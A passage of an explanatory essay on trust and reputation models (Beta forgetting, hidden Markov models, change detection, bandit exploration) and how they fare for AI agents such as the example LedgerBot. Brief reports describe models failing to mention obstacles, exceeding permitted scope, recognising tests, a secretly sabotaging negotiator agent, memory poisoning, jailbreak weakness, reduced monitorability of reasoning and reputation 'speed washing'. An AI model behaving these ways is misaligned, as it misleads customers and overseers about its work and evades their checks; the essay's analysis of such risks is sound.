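Parhizkar and colleagues also compared their method with a trustor that knew the best steady trustee from the start and used only that one. The Page-Hinkley trustor's failure rate was never more than about 10% higher than that trustor's. When 80% of the trustees were changing, it was up to 26% lower, because the few steady trustees were often mediocre and the changing ones were worth using while they were good.

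### How far the studies really disagree

Parhizkar and colleagues write that their results don't support earlier claims that HMMs outperform the Beta model, with or without forgetting. This is a fair objection to the single-trustee test by Moe and colleagues, but less fair to ElSalamouny and colleagues, who found that the Beta model with well-chosen forgetting does slightly better than HMMs when the trustee is stable.

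Most of the trustees in the 2022 study are stable in this sense. In three of the five patterns, they change once or twice in the whole run, and in the regular pattern they change every 63 rounds on average. Forgetting had a lower average failure rate than the HMM in all 16 of these settings. The HMM had the lower rate in all four settings with random behaviour, where one interaction gives no information about the next. Some of the gaps are tiny, and the study tested for significance only against its own method. Still, these differences are what one would expect from the 2009 results.

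RaPTaR fell from first place to last in many settings for a different reason. It detects changes in the pooled outcomes of a group, and Player and Griffiths tested it on groups whose members did change together and, in most experiments, repeated earlier behaviour. The ten trustees in the later study didn't form such groups and the trustor had no witnesses, so RaPTaR had far less data to detect a change. The later study also recorded outcomes only as successes or failures, whereas RaPTaR's test can use finer grades.

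### An unequal start

The HMM in the 2022 study began with about ten outcomes per trustee, compared with 300 in the test by ElSalamouny and colleagues. Because trustees were chosen at random for the first 100 interactions, some had even fewer, and in over 40% of runs at least one would have had five or fewer. A two-state HMM has five parameters to estimate from these outcomes. ElSalamouny had already found in an earlier thesis that the Beta model does better with short records, so this part of the result was to be expected. In a further test with 30 trustees, the HMM sometimes did noticeably worse, and Parhizkar and colleagues suggest that it needs much more training data as the number of trustees grows.

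Errors from short records do more harm when a trustor chooses the trustee with the highest of ten estimates. A trustee with a success rate of 0.5 has a one in eight chance of starting with three successes. The Beta model would then estimate its success rate at 0.8, but a model fitted by maximum likelihood can estimate it at 1 and rank it above a trustee with 95 successes in 100. With only one trustee, the same error would make the estimate worse but couldn't lead the trustor to choose the wrong partner.

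The forgetting factor was also at a disadvantage, because Parhizkar and colleagues fixed it at 0.8, which gives an effective memory of only five interactions. They point out that the estimate for a trustee with eight successes and two failures can range from 0.57 to 0.80, depending on when the failures happened. The ordinary Beta model gives 0.75 in every case. With this forgetting factor, over a long record, a trustee with a steady success rate of 0.7 would have a higher estimate than one with a steady rate of 0.8 nearly a third of the time.

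By contrast, they tuned the Page-Hinkley threshold on the first pattern, in which trustees turn bad once. This tuning can't explain all of Page-Hinkley's success, because the method beat forgetting in only two of the four settings with that pattern. It also beat forgetting in all four settings with random behaviour, but its failure rates there were identical to those of the ordinary Beta model, which is the same as forgetting with a factor of r = 1. A trustor using forgetting could therefore have tied with Page-Hinkley in those four settings by choosing that factor.

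### Accurate estimates and good choices

Parhizkar and colleagues use an example to explain why they measured failures as well as errors. Nine trustees have a success rate of 0.2 and the tenth has 0.6. Method A estimates the tenth at 0 and is exactly right about the other nine, so its average error is 0.06. Method B estimates the tenth at 0.4 and the other nine at 0, so its average error is 0.2. Although A is more than three times as accurate, a trustor who uses it never picks the tenth trustee and fails 80% of the time, while a trustor who uses B always picks the tenth and fails 40% of the time.

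But a low failure rate isn't enough for every decision. A buyer who has decided to buy needs only the right ranking, but one who might not buy, or might pay extra for insurance, needs to know whether the best seller's success rate is 0.6 or 0.95. Method B underestimates success rates, and it would be dangerous for such a buyer if it overestimated them instead.

The 2022 study's results on accuracy are less one-sided than its results on failures. The Page-Hinkley method's average error stayed at or below the HMM's throughout the run in 13 of 20 settings. In six others, the HMM started out less accurate but later became the more accurate of the two, partly because the Page-Hinkley trustor stops updating its estimate of any agent it drops. The Page-Hinkley method was more accurate than the ordinary Beta model in eight settings and less accurate in seven, and neither was clearly better in the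 other five.

Even two measures of accuracy can rank the same estimates differently. Suppose the true success rate is 0.95. An estimate of 0.999 has a smaller absolute error than an estimate of 0.85. But its relative entropy is 0.148, almost three times the 0.051 for the lower estimate, because it puts the chance of failure at one in a thousand when the true chance is one in twenty. Relative entropy, which ElSalamouny and colleagues used, therefore suits cases in which an unexpected failure would do serious harm.

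A recent experiment with AI agents found an even wider gap between knowing whom to trust and benefiting from it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language models negotiate over a series of projects, with four votes out of five needed for a deal. One of the five secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The others kept trust scores from one game to the next and could identify the saboteur within a few games. One version of the scores used a Beta model with a forgetting factor. Agreement rates rose by up to 23 percentage points when the agents had explicit guidance on how to use the scores, but without it they didn't reach significantly more agreements than agents with no scores. The saboteur's aim never changed, so the experiment didn't test how well the methods track change, but it suggests that a better tracking method would do little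 for an agent that ignores its output.

### What the trustor never sees

A trustor with only one trustee gets an outcome from every interaction, but a trustor that picks one trustee out of ten learns nothing new about the other nine.

This means that an estimate that is too low can last indefinitely, while one that is too high usually gets corrected. Suppose a buyer has a regular seller with a known success rate of 0.45 and tries a newcomer whose true rate is 0.8. One time in five, the newcomer's first sale fails. The buyer's Beta estimate for the newcomer then drops to 1/3, so the buyer goes back to the regular seller and never learns that the newcomer is better. If the newcomer had been bad but lucky on the first sale, the buyer would have come back and soon found out.

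Player (2019) points out in *Trust assessment in the context of unrepresentative information* that trust models encourage repeated dealings with the same few agents, which increases uncertainty about everyone else. The simplest remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing a partner who doesn't have the highest estimate. In Player and Griffiths's simulations, some exploration improved the results, and RaPTaR gained the most because it made better use of the new outcomes. When 30% of choices were random, average outcomes fell slightly because agents wasted interactions on partners they already knew to be poor.

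When agents share what they find, each needs to explore much less. With 20 agents and an exploration rate of 20%, any one agent tries a particular partner at random only once in 95 rounds. If all the agents share their results, they get a new outcome from a random trial of that partner about every five rounds. The lone trustor in the 2022 study had no reports from others and stopped exploring after its first 100 interactions. The study's results therefore apply to a trustor that always picks its current favourite, and the methods could rank differently for one that keeps checking other partners.

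Researchers in statistics and machine learning study the same trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. When the payouts can change, a common solution combines forgetting with a bonus for uncertainty. After every round, the trustor multiplies the counts of all trustees by r, including those it didn't use. It then picks the trustee with the highest value of

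weighted success rate + √(0.5 ln n ÷ N),

where N is the weighted number of interactions with that trustee and n is the total for all trustees. The number 0.5 sets how much the trustor explores. While a trustee goes unused, its N shrinks and its bonus grows, until the trustor tries it again.

When two trustees have steady success rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the worse one gets about 17% of the interactions at r = 0.99 and about 5% at r = 0.999. By checking on the worse trustee, the trustor loses about three successes per hundred interactions in the first case and about one in the second, but it will find out if that trustee improves. This is more efficient than choosing at random, because a trustee with a success rate of 0.1 needs a much larger bonus before the trustor tries it again.

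*The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI agents that exchange knowledge. Forgetting keeps their uncertainty above zero, so another observation always has some value to them. But a trustor's uncertainty about a trustee nobody is using grows only if old outcomes lose weight as time passes. In the 2022 study, they lose weight only when a new outcome arrives, so that uncertainty never grows.

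Another option is to explore more when there are signs of change. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) describes a rule by Hoogendoorn and colleagues in which the trustor keeps a slow and a fast trust estimate for each trustee. A large gap between the two means the trustee has recently changed, so the trustor explores more. For example, if a seller's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.4, a slow average with r = 0.99 is still at about 0.85 after ten sales, while a fast one with r = 0.9 is down to 0.57. When there are no gaps, the trustor always picks the trustee with the highest reputation. This avoids needless checks, but it fails if the only trustee to change is one the trustor has stopped using.

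Language models appear to check reliable partners less without being told to. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how often models verified a partner's work in a series of games. With an always reliable partner, the four most capable models made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks than they did without any history. GPT-5.1, for instance, went from 2.8 checks per game to 0.4. That saves effort as long as the partner stays reliable. But if half of the partner's work turned bad, a model making 0.4 checks per game would take five games on average to find the first fault, while one making 2.8 would usually find it in the first game.

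### Letting the trustee keep the record

A trustee sees all of its own outcomes, whoever it works for, so letting it judge itself is one way to deal with the missing data. The CA model does this by having trustees decide whether to take on a task. *A biologically inspired computational trust model for open multi-agent systems* (2024) compared CA with FIRE, in which the trustor chooses. Both did much worse when trustees switched from one level of performance to another, but FIRE clearly outperformed CA.

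Lygizou and Kalles (2025), in *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, then added one rule to CA. After each task, a trustee checks its own performance and classifies itself as a bad provider if the result is below a threshold. A single poor result triggers this, so there is almost no detection delay. With this rule, CA did better than FIRE when trustees switched performance levels, and better than the old version of CA in every condition tested.

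The simulations assume that trustees are honest and willing. A faulty sensor could follow the rule and withdraw, but a seller planning a fraud would go on accepting orders. FIRE leaves the judgement to the trustor, so it doesn't depend on the trustee's honesty. The two results are therefore useful when trustees fail by accident, but give little guidance on which model would do better against cheats.

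### Why real records are harder to use

In a simulation, the researcher knows each trustee's true success rate and can find out what would have happened if the trustor had chosen differently. Records from a real marketplace contain neither.

When the true rate is unknown, a study has to compare estimates with single outcomes, as Wang, Hang and Singh did with the ratings of five Amazon sellers. The choice of error measure then matters a great deal, because absolute error can favour the wrong forecast. Suppose a seller succeeds in 80% of sales. A buyer who always forecasts 0.8 is off by 0.2 when a sale succeeds and by 0.8 when it fails, for an average absolute error of 0.32. A buyer who always forecasts 1 has an average absolute error of only 0.20. Average squared error ranks the two forecasts correctly, at 0.16 for the forecast of 0.8 and 0.20 for the forecast of 1.

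Real data shows only how the chosen seller behaved, which is a bigger obstacle to repeating the 2022 study. If a method recommends seller B but the buyer chose seller A, the record doesn't show whether B would have delivered. Kokkodis's study of an online labour market could rank only workers whom employers had already hired. A researcher could count just the purchases where the buyer chose the seller the method recommends, but with ten equally popular sellers that might leave one purchase in ten. Even those would be a biased sample if buyers had good reasons for their choices, such as a private message from the seller. A marketplace could avoid this problem by randomly varying which seller it recommends to some of its buyers and comparing how many of their orders fail.

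## Does a track record predict an AI agent that can be altered behind the same name?

The tests so far assume that each name belongs to one trustee, whose behaviour may change. This assumption is weak for an AI agent built on a language model. Such an agent is a program that reads instructions, uses the model to decide what to do, and acts through tools such as email or a payment system. The operator, the person or company running the agent, can replace the instructions, the model or the tools and keep the agent's name and ratings.

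Suppose a firm pays for an invoice-checking agent named LedgerBot, which has handled 190 of its last 200 batches correctly. The Beta model estimates the probability that it will handle the next batch correctly at 191/202, or 0.95. If the operator switched LedgerBot to a cheaper model last night, that estimate is based only on the old model's work.

### What can change, and who finds out

| Part | Example of a change | How LedgerBot's customers could find out |
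|---|---|---|
| Model | The maker releases a new version | The maker's announcement, if customers know which model LedgerBot uses |
| Instructions | The operator tells the agent to work faster | Only from outcomes, unless the operator discloses it |
| Memory | The operator deletes old notes, or an attacker adds false ones | Only from outcomes |
| Tools | The agent gains the ability to make payments | A request for permission, if the account is the customer's |
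| Operator | Another company buys LedgerBot | News or company records |

New models are the most visible of these changes. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that OpenAI put two new models into its workplace product, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface on 17 November 2026. Codex kept its name. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* developer documentation links to a changelog and a deprecations page, so LedgerBot's operator can follow such changes, but LedgerBot's customers can't unless the operator tells them which model the agent uses.

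Even recording the model's name may not identify the version that produced an outcome. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an update to both models, published on 7 October, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists another update to Luna, dated 29 October. A customer who recorded every outcome that month under "GPT-6 Luna" could have combined results from three versions.

Changes to the other parts usually leave no public trace. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) points out that Google's protocol for communication between agents hides an agent's workings by design, and that each agent's description is self-reported. The paper also cites an attack that planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate, using only ordinary queries.

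Some changes don't show in outcomes either. Before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several variants that had the same underlying model but different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with the outer filters switched off, that rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout, so somebody who saw only those would have recorded no change.

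### New versions are not better or worse at everything

OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, so the same model can report obstacles more often in one product than in another.

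In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report on the models, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) had also declined, and that OpenAI adjusted the models' refusals in response.

The previous upgrade was uneven too. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted scope in 48% of cases in a test of difficult or impossible tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none, with both models running without production safeguards. OpenAI's safety overview reports that the newer model is much harder to hijack with instructions hidden in what it reads. However, InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model is also substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

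An agent that stops mentioning obstacles does particular damage to a trust estimate, because customers may record its failures as successes. Suppose LedgerBot can't complete one batch in ten because of a missing file. The old version mentions the missing file 80% of the time and the new one 60%, and the customer records a failure only when LedgerBot mentions it. The recorded success rate rises from 92% to 94%, although the true rate is 90% for both versions. No forgetting factor or change detector can correct this, because the recorded outcomes are wrong. The customer would have to check some batches independently.

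All these comparisons come from tests run before or at release, which may be quite different from a customer's own tasks. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor, and expects test results to become more misleading over time. If he is right, two versions with equal scores may not be equally reliable in use.

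### Can an agent drift with no update at all?

Rath (2026) argues in *Agent Drift* that groups of cooperating agents can gradually get worse over many interactions even if nobody changes the model. Rath measures this with a stability index that combines twelve quantities, including the similarity of answers to similar questions, the order in which agents use their tools, the length of their output and how often a human has to step in. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline.

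In 847 simulated workflows, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. The projected success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for those that had drifted.

These numbers come from a simulation, not from deployed agents. Rath modelled the agents on the general characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models, so the speed of the decline depends on how the simulation represents drift. The simulation can show what an index like this would detect, and how much a remedy might help if real agents drifted in the same way. For example, the index fell from 0.94 to 0.67 over 200 interactions without any remedy, but only to 0.89 with all three of Rath's remedies combined. The simulation can't show how often or how soon real agents drift.

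Part of the gap in success rates also follows from how the index is defined. The index falls when errors change and humans intervene more often, so a low index partly reflects that a workflow went wrong. An agent that finds a shorter way to do the job would also lose points for stability. Hu and colleagues nonetheless cite the paper as evidence that agents "drift measurably".

There is better evidence for change within a single conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Lu and others on real models, therapy-style and philosophical exchanges made a model drift from its trained character about seven times faster. A new conversation starts without that history, so I would treat the drift as an effect of context more than a lasting change in the agent. Still, LedgerBot's record on short batches is weak evidence of how it would behave in a day-long negotiation with a supplier.

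Ideally, a customer would give the deployed agent the same tasks every month and have an independent judge assess the answers. This would distinguish a change in the agent from a change in the work it is given.

### The argument that reputation has nothing to hold on to

Hu and colleagues think the problem goes beyond an outdated record. They say reputation both informs others about past conduct and punishes bad conduct, which gives people a reason to improve. In their account, this requires eight conditions: persistent identity, behavioural continuity, repeated interaction, memory, observability, sensitivity to sanctions, difficulty in creating new identities, and social learning (others see the punishment and learn from it). Humans roughly meet these conditions because they have bodies, which persist, suffer and can't be copied easily.

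Language-model agents, they argue, are "ontologically dissociative". The comparison is with dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states. They give four reasons:

- "Modular assemblage" means that an agent consists of parts that somebody can swap one by one.
- "Persona fluidity" means that its character depends on instructions and can change with them.
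- "Detachable memory" means that the model's weights stay fixed in use, while its other memories can be deleted or edited.
- "Trivial fungibility" means that anyone running the agent can copy or replace it at almost no cost.

These lead to four failures.

| What fails | Main causes | Conditions no longer met |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Modular assemblage, trivial fungibility | Persistent identity, costly identity |
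| Predictability | Persona fluidity, modular assemblage | Behavioural continuity, repeated interaction with the same agent, informative observation |
| Credibility | The two failures above | Scores no longer reflect how trustworthy the agent is |
| Rehabilitability | Detachable memory, trivial fungibility | Memory, sensitivity to sanctions, social learning |

The first failure arises because ratings attach to an agent's "container", such as its name or digital wallet, while its behaviour depends on its "configuration", which is its model, instructions, tools and memory. An operator can therefore swap the configuration and keep the ratings, or drop a badly rated container and start another. Someone else can copy a trusted agent, alter the copy and benefit from its resemblance to the original.

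A high score can then do harm, because people delegate more important work to an agent that has one. Hu and colleagues describe "speed washing", in which an agent completes many low-value tasks within hours and then exploits its record on one valuable task. The fake eBay painting scheme worked the same way, but much more slowly.

They illustrate the last failure with a thought experiment about a "virtual jail". If an operator writes into an agent's context that it has been punished, the agent may produce an apology and a promise to do better, but it retains nothing from the punishment once the context resets.

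They also use a result by Nowak and Sigmund, in which cooperation through reputation lasts only if q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing another party's reputation, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the recipient. If c is 2 and b is 10, q must be above 0.2. Suppose agents know each other's ratings 30% of the time, but half of those ratings belong to a configuration that is no longer running. If only the ratings that still apply are counted, q is 0.15, which is too low for cooperation to last.

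### How much of the argument holds?

I find the point about names hard to dispute, but the conclusion about prediction seems too strong. A car model's reliability ratings are useful even though cars don't care about their reputation, because prediction needs only some continuity between the cars in the record and the next one. Hu and colleagues partly accept this. They call reputation "impossible" as a basis for expectations about an agent's inner commitments, but only "degraded" as a basis for relying on statistical regularities. Forgetting factors and hidden Markov models are meant to cope with degraded regularities.

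They also discuss RepuNet, a reputation system that did work for language-model agents, and attribute its success to persistent identities, stable configurations and the absence of attackers. If they are right, the practical question is how closely a real market can approach those conditions. Two obvious ways to try are tying an agent's track record to its configuration and holding its operator responsible.

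### Tying the record to a version

If customers know when LedgerBot's model changed, they can start a new record, keep the old one, or carry over part of it. The table compares these options in the Beta model for the record of 190 correct batches and 10 wrong ones.

| Batches since the update | Keep everything | Keep 10% of the old counts | Start again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
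| 10 correct | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 6 correct, 4 wrong | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

The right fraction depends on how much versions usually differ. Suppose the old version's success rate is p, and the new version's rate follows a Beta distribution with mean p and standard deviation σ. The old record is then worth as much as

p(1 − p)/σ² − 1

outcomes from the new version, however long it is. With p = 0.95 and σ = 0.05, that is 18 outcomes, close to the middle option in the table. If versions differ by only 0.02, it is about 118. Because upgrades are uneven, a careful customer would use a different σ for each kind of task, and after the November release would carry over less of the record on reporting obstacles.

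Knowing about most changes also helps the customer deal with the unannounced ones. If LedgerBot changes once in 50 batches on average and its operator announces four out of five changes, a silent change happens only once in 250 batches on average. The customer can therefore use a longer memory between resets.

Operators may not announce changes honestly, so Hu and colleagues favour "configuration binding", a cryptographic link between an agent's identity and its model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Researchers are working on ways to prove that a configuration is intact without revealing what it contains.

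It is hard to decide what counts as a change. Hu and colleagues call this the granularity problem. If LedgerBot handles 20 batches a week and its operator edits the instructions every weekend, a full reset after each edit means the estimate starts every Monday at 0.5 and can reach at most 21/22 by the end of the week. If every new memory counts as a change and LedgerBot stores one after each batch, the estimate never leaves 0.5.

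Automatic resets would also help bad agents, just as free new names help bad sellers. An operator could bring a low estimate back up to 0.5 by changing one word of the instructions. A sensible rule would not let a reset raise an estimate until the new configuration had behaved well enough to justify the increase.

An operator can learn sooner how an updated agent behaves by running old tasks through the new version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes forecasting misbehaviour this way, using the company's own Codex traffic. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes the general method, which replays earlier conversations using the candidate model and simulates its tool use. OpenAI found that this improved its risk estimates across several GPT-5 releases and made models less likely to recognise that they were being tested.

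LedgerBot's customer could similarly test the new version on 100 old batches whose correct results are known. If it gets 97 right, its estimate starts at 98/102, or 0.96, instead of 0.5. This estimate is reliable only to the extent that new invoices resemble the old ones.

Customers could also learn from one another. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that most of the agents it covered rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Agents that share a model resemble the groups in Player and Griffiths's simulations, whose members change together, so customers who pooled their outcomes after an update could discover a problem within days. But a firm that divides its work among three agents for safety is less protected if all three use the same model.

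### Holding the operator responsible

A bad rating may have no effect on a language model with fixed weights, but its operator loses customers. Hu and colleagues agree that this pressure on the operator works for today's services, where the operator can be identified. They expect it to fail as agents hire other agents, because the nearest human will be blamed for actions they had little control over. Eventually there may be nobody to punish, and they cite agents that already control their own digital wallets.

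That is a reason for caution about such agents, but a customer can refuse to deal with an agent that has no responsible owner. A marketplace can also require a deposit. If a fraud earns $2,000 and the operator loses the deposit half the time, the deposit must exceed $4,000 to make fraud unprofitable. The deposit works just as well after a change of model, because the operator pays whichever model committed the fraud. Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make fake identities uneconomical, but object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation, a change many customers would welcome.

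Still, liability doesn't make a forecast more accurate. Knowing they will be compensated for a wrong batch doesn't help a customer predict whether the next one will be right.

### Two designs for AI agents

In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose keeping a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work and giving more weight to recent, well-verified evidence. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate and ten security audits that only automated scanners have checked. A newer agent has a success rate of 88% on 50 debugging tasks and 85% on 30 security audits, which human experts reviewed. For an audit of a system holding $10 million, the first agent would rank higher on a single overall score, but the second ranks higher when the cards are used.

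Verification matters because a weak check lets bad work through. Suppose an agent does 60% of audits properly. If experts check its work and catch every bad audit, the agent has a 0.6% chance of passing ten in a row. If a scanner checks the work instead and misses half of the bad audits, the chance rises to 11%.

The design is a proposal that hasn't been tested experimentally. It ranks types of verification by strength but doesn't specify how many scans equal one expert review. Each piece of evidence includes the agent, task, method of verification, outcome, strength, time and any later dispute, but not the agent's version. LedgerBot's old successes would therefore stay on its card after a change of model, and would lose weight only with age. A version field would be easy to add if operators disclosed the version.

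Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ev-Trust*, look at the replies themselves. Let S measure how well a reply answers the request, and D how far it is from the agent's usual replies. Each reply multiplies the odds that the agent is trustworthy by

(e^(kS) − 1)/(e^(λD) − 1),

where k and λ set how much the two measures matter. With both at 2, a good reply (S = 0.8) in the agent's usual manner (D = 0.3) multiplies the odds by 4.8. An equally good reply that is unlike the earlier ones (D = 1) multiplies them by 0.62. So the formula can give an early warning of a swap, but it would also reduce trust in an agent whose new model is just as good and writes differently. It contains no forgetting either.

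The estimate affects the agent's expected revenue, because trusted agents get more work at higher pay. Suppose a job pays 10, doing it well costs 4, and fraud has an expected penalty of 1. Fraud earns 3 more than honest work on that job. If it also lowers the agent's chance of selection from 0.8 to 0.4 and its future pay from 10 to 5, the value of the trust placed in it falls from 8α to 2α, where α is the weight on future work. Honesty is more profitable if 6α is more than 3, which means α is above 0.5.

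In simulations, this mechanism eliminated malicious strategies and raised the group's revenue. But Wang and colleagues assume that agents adopt whatever strategy earns more. For a model with fixed weights, the operator would have to change its strategy, perhaps by rewriting the instructions.

Public registries may offer less protection than either design. Hu and colleagues report that under ERC-8004, a standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, an agent's identity is tied to a wallet address, so the agent keeps its reputation when its operator replaces the software behind it. They discuss several other registries and identity schemes without mentioning one that discounts old ratings, and a customer shouldn't assume that any does. If a registry publishes dated ratings instead of only an average such as 0.95, the customer can apply a forgetting factor and discard ratings from before a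 known update.
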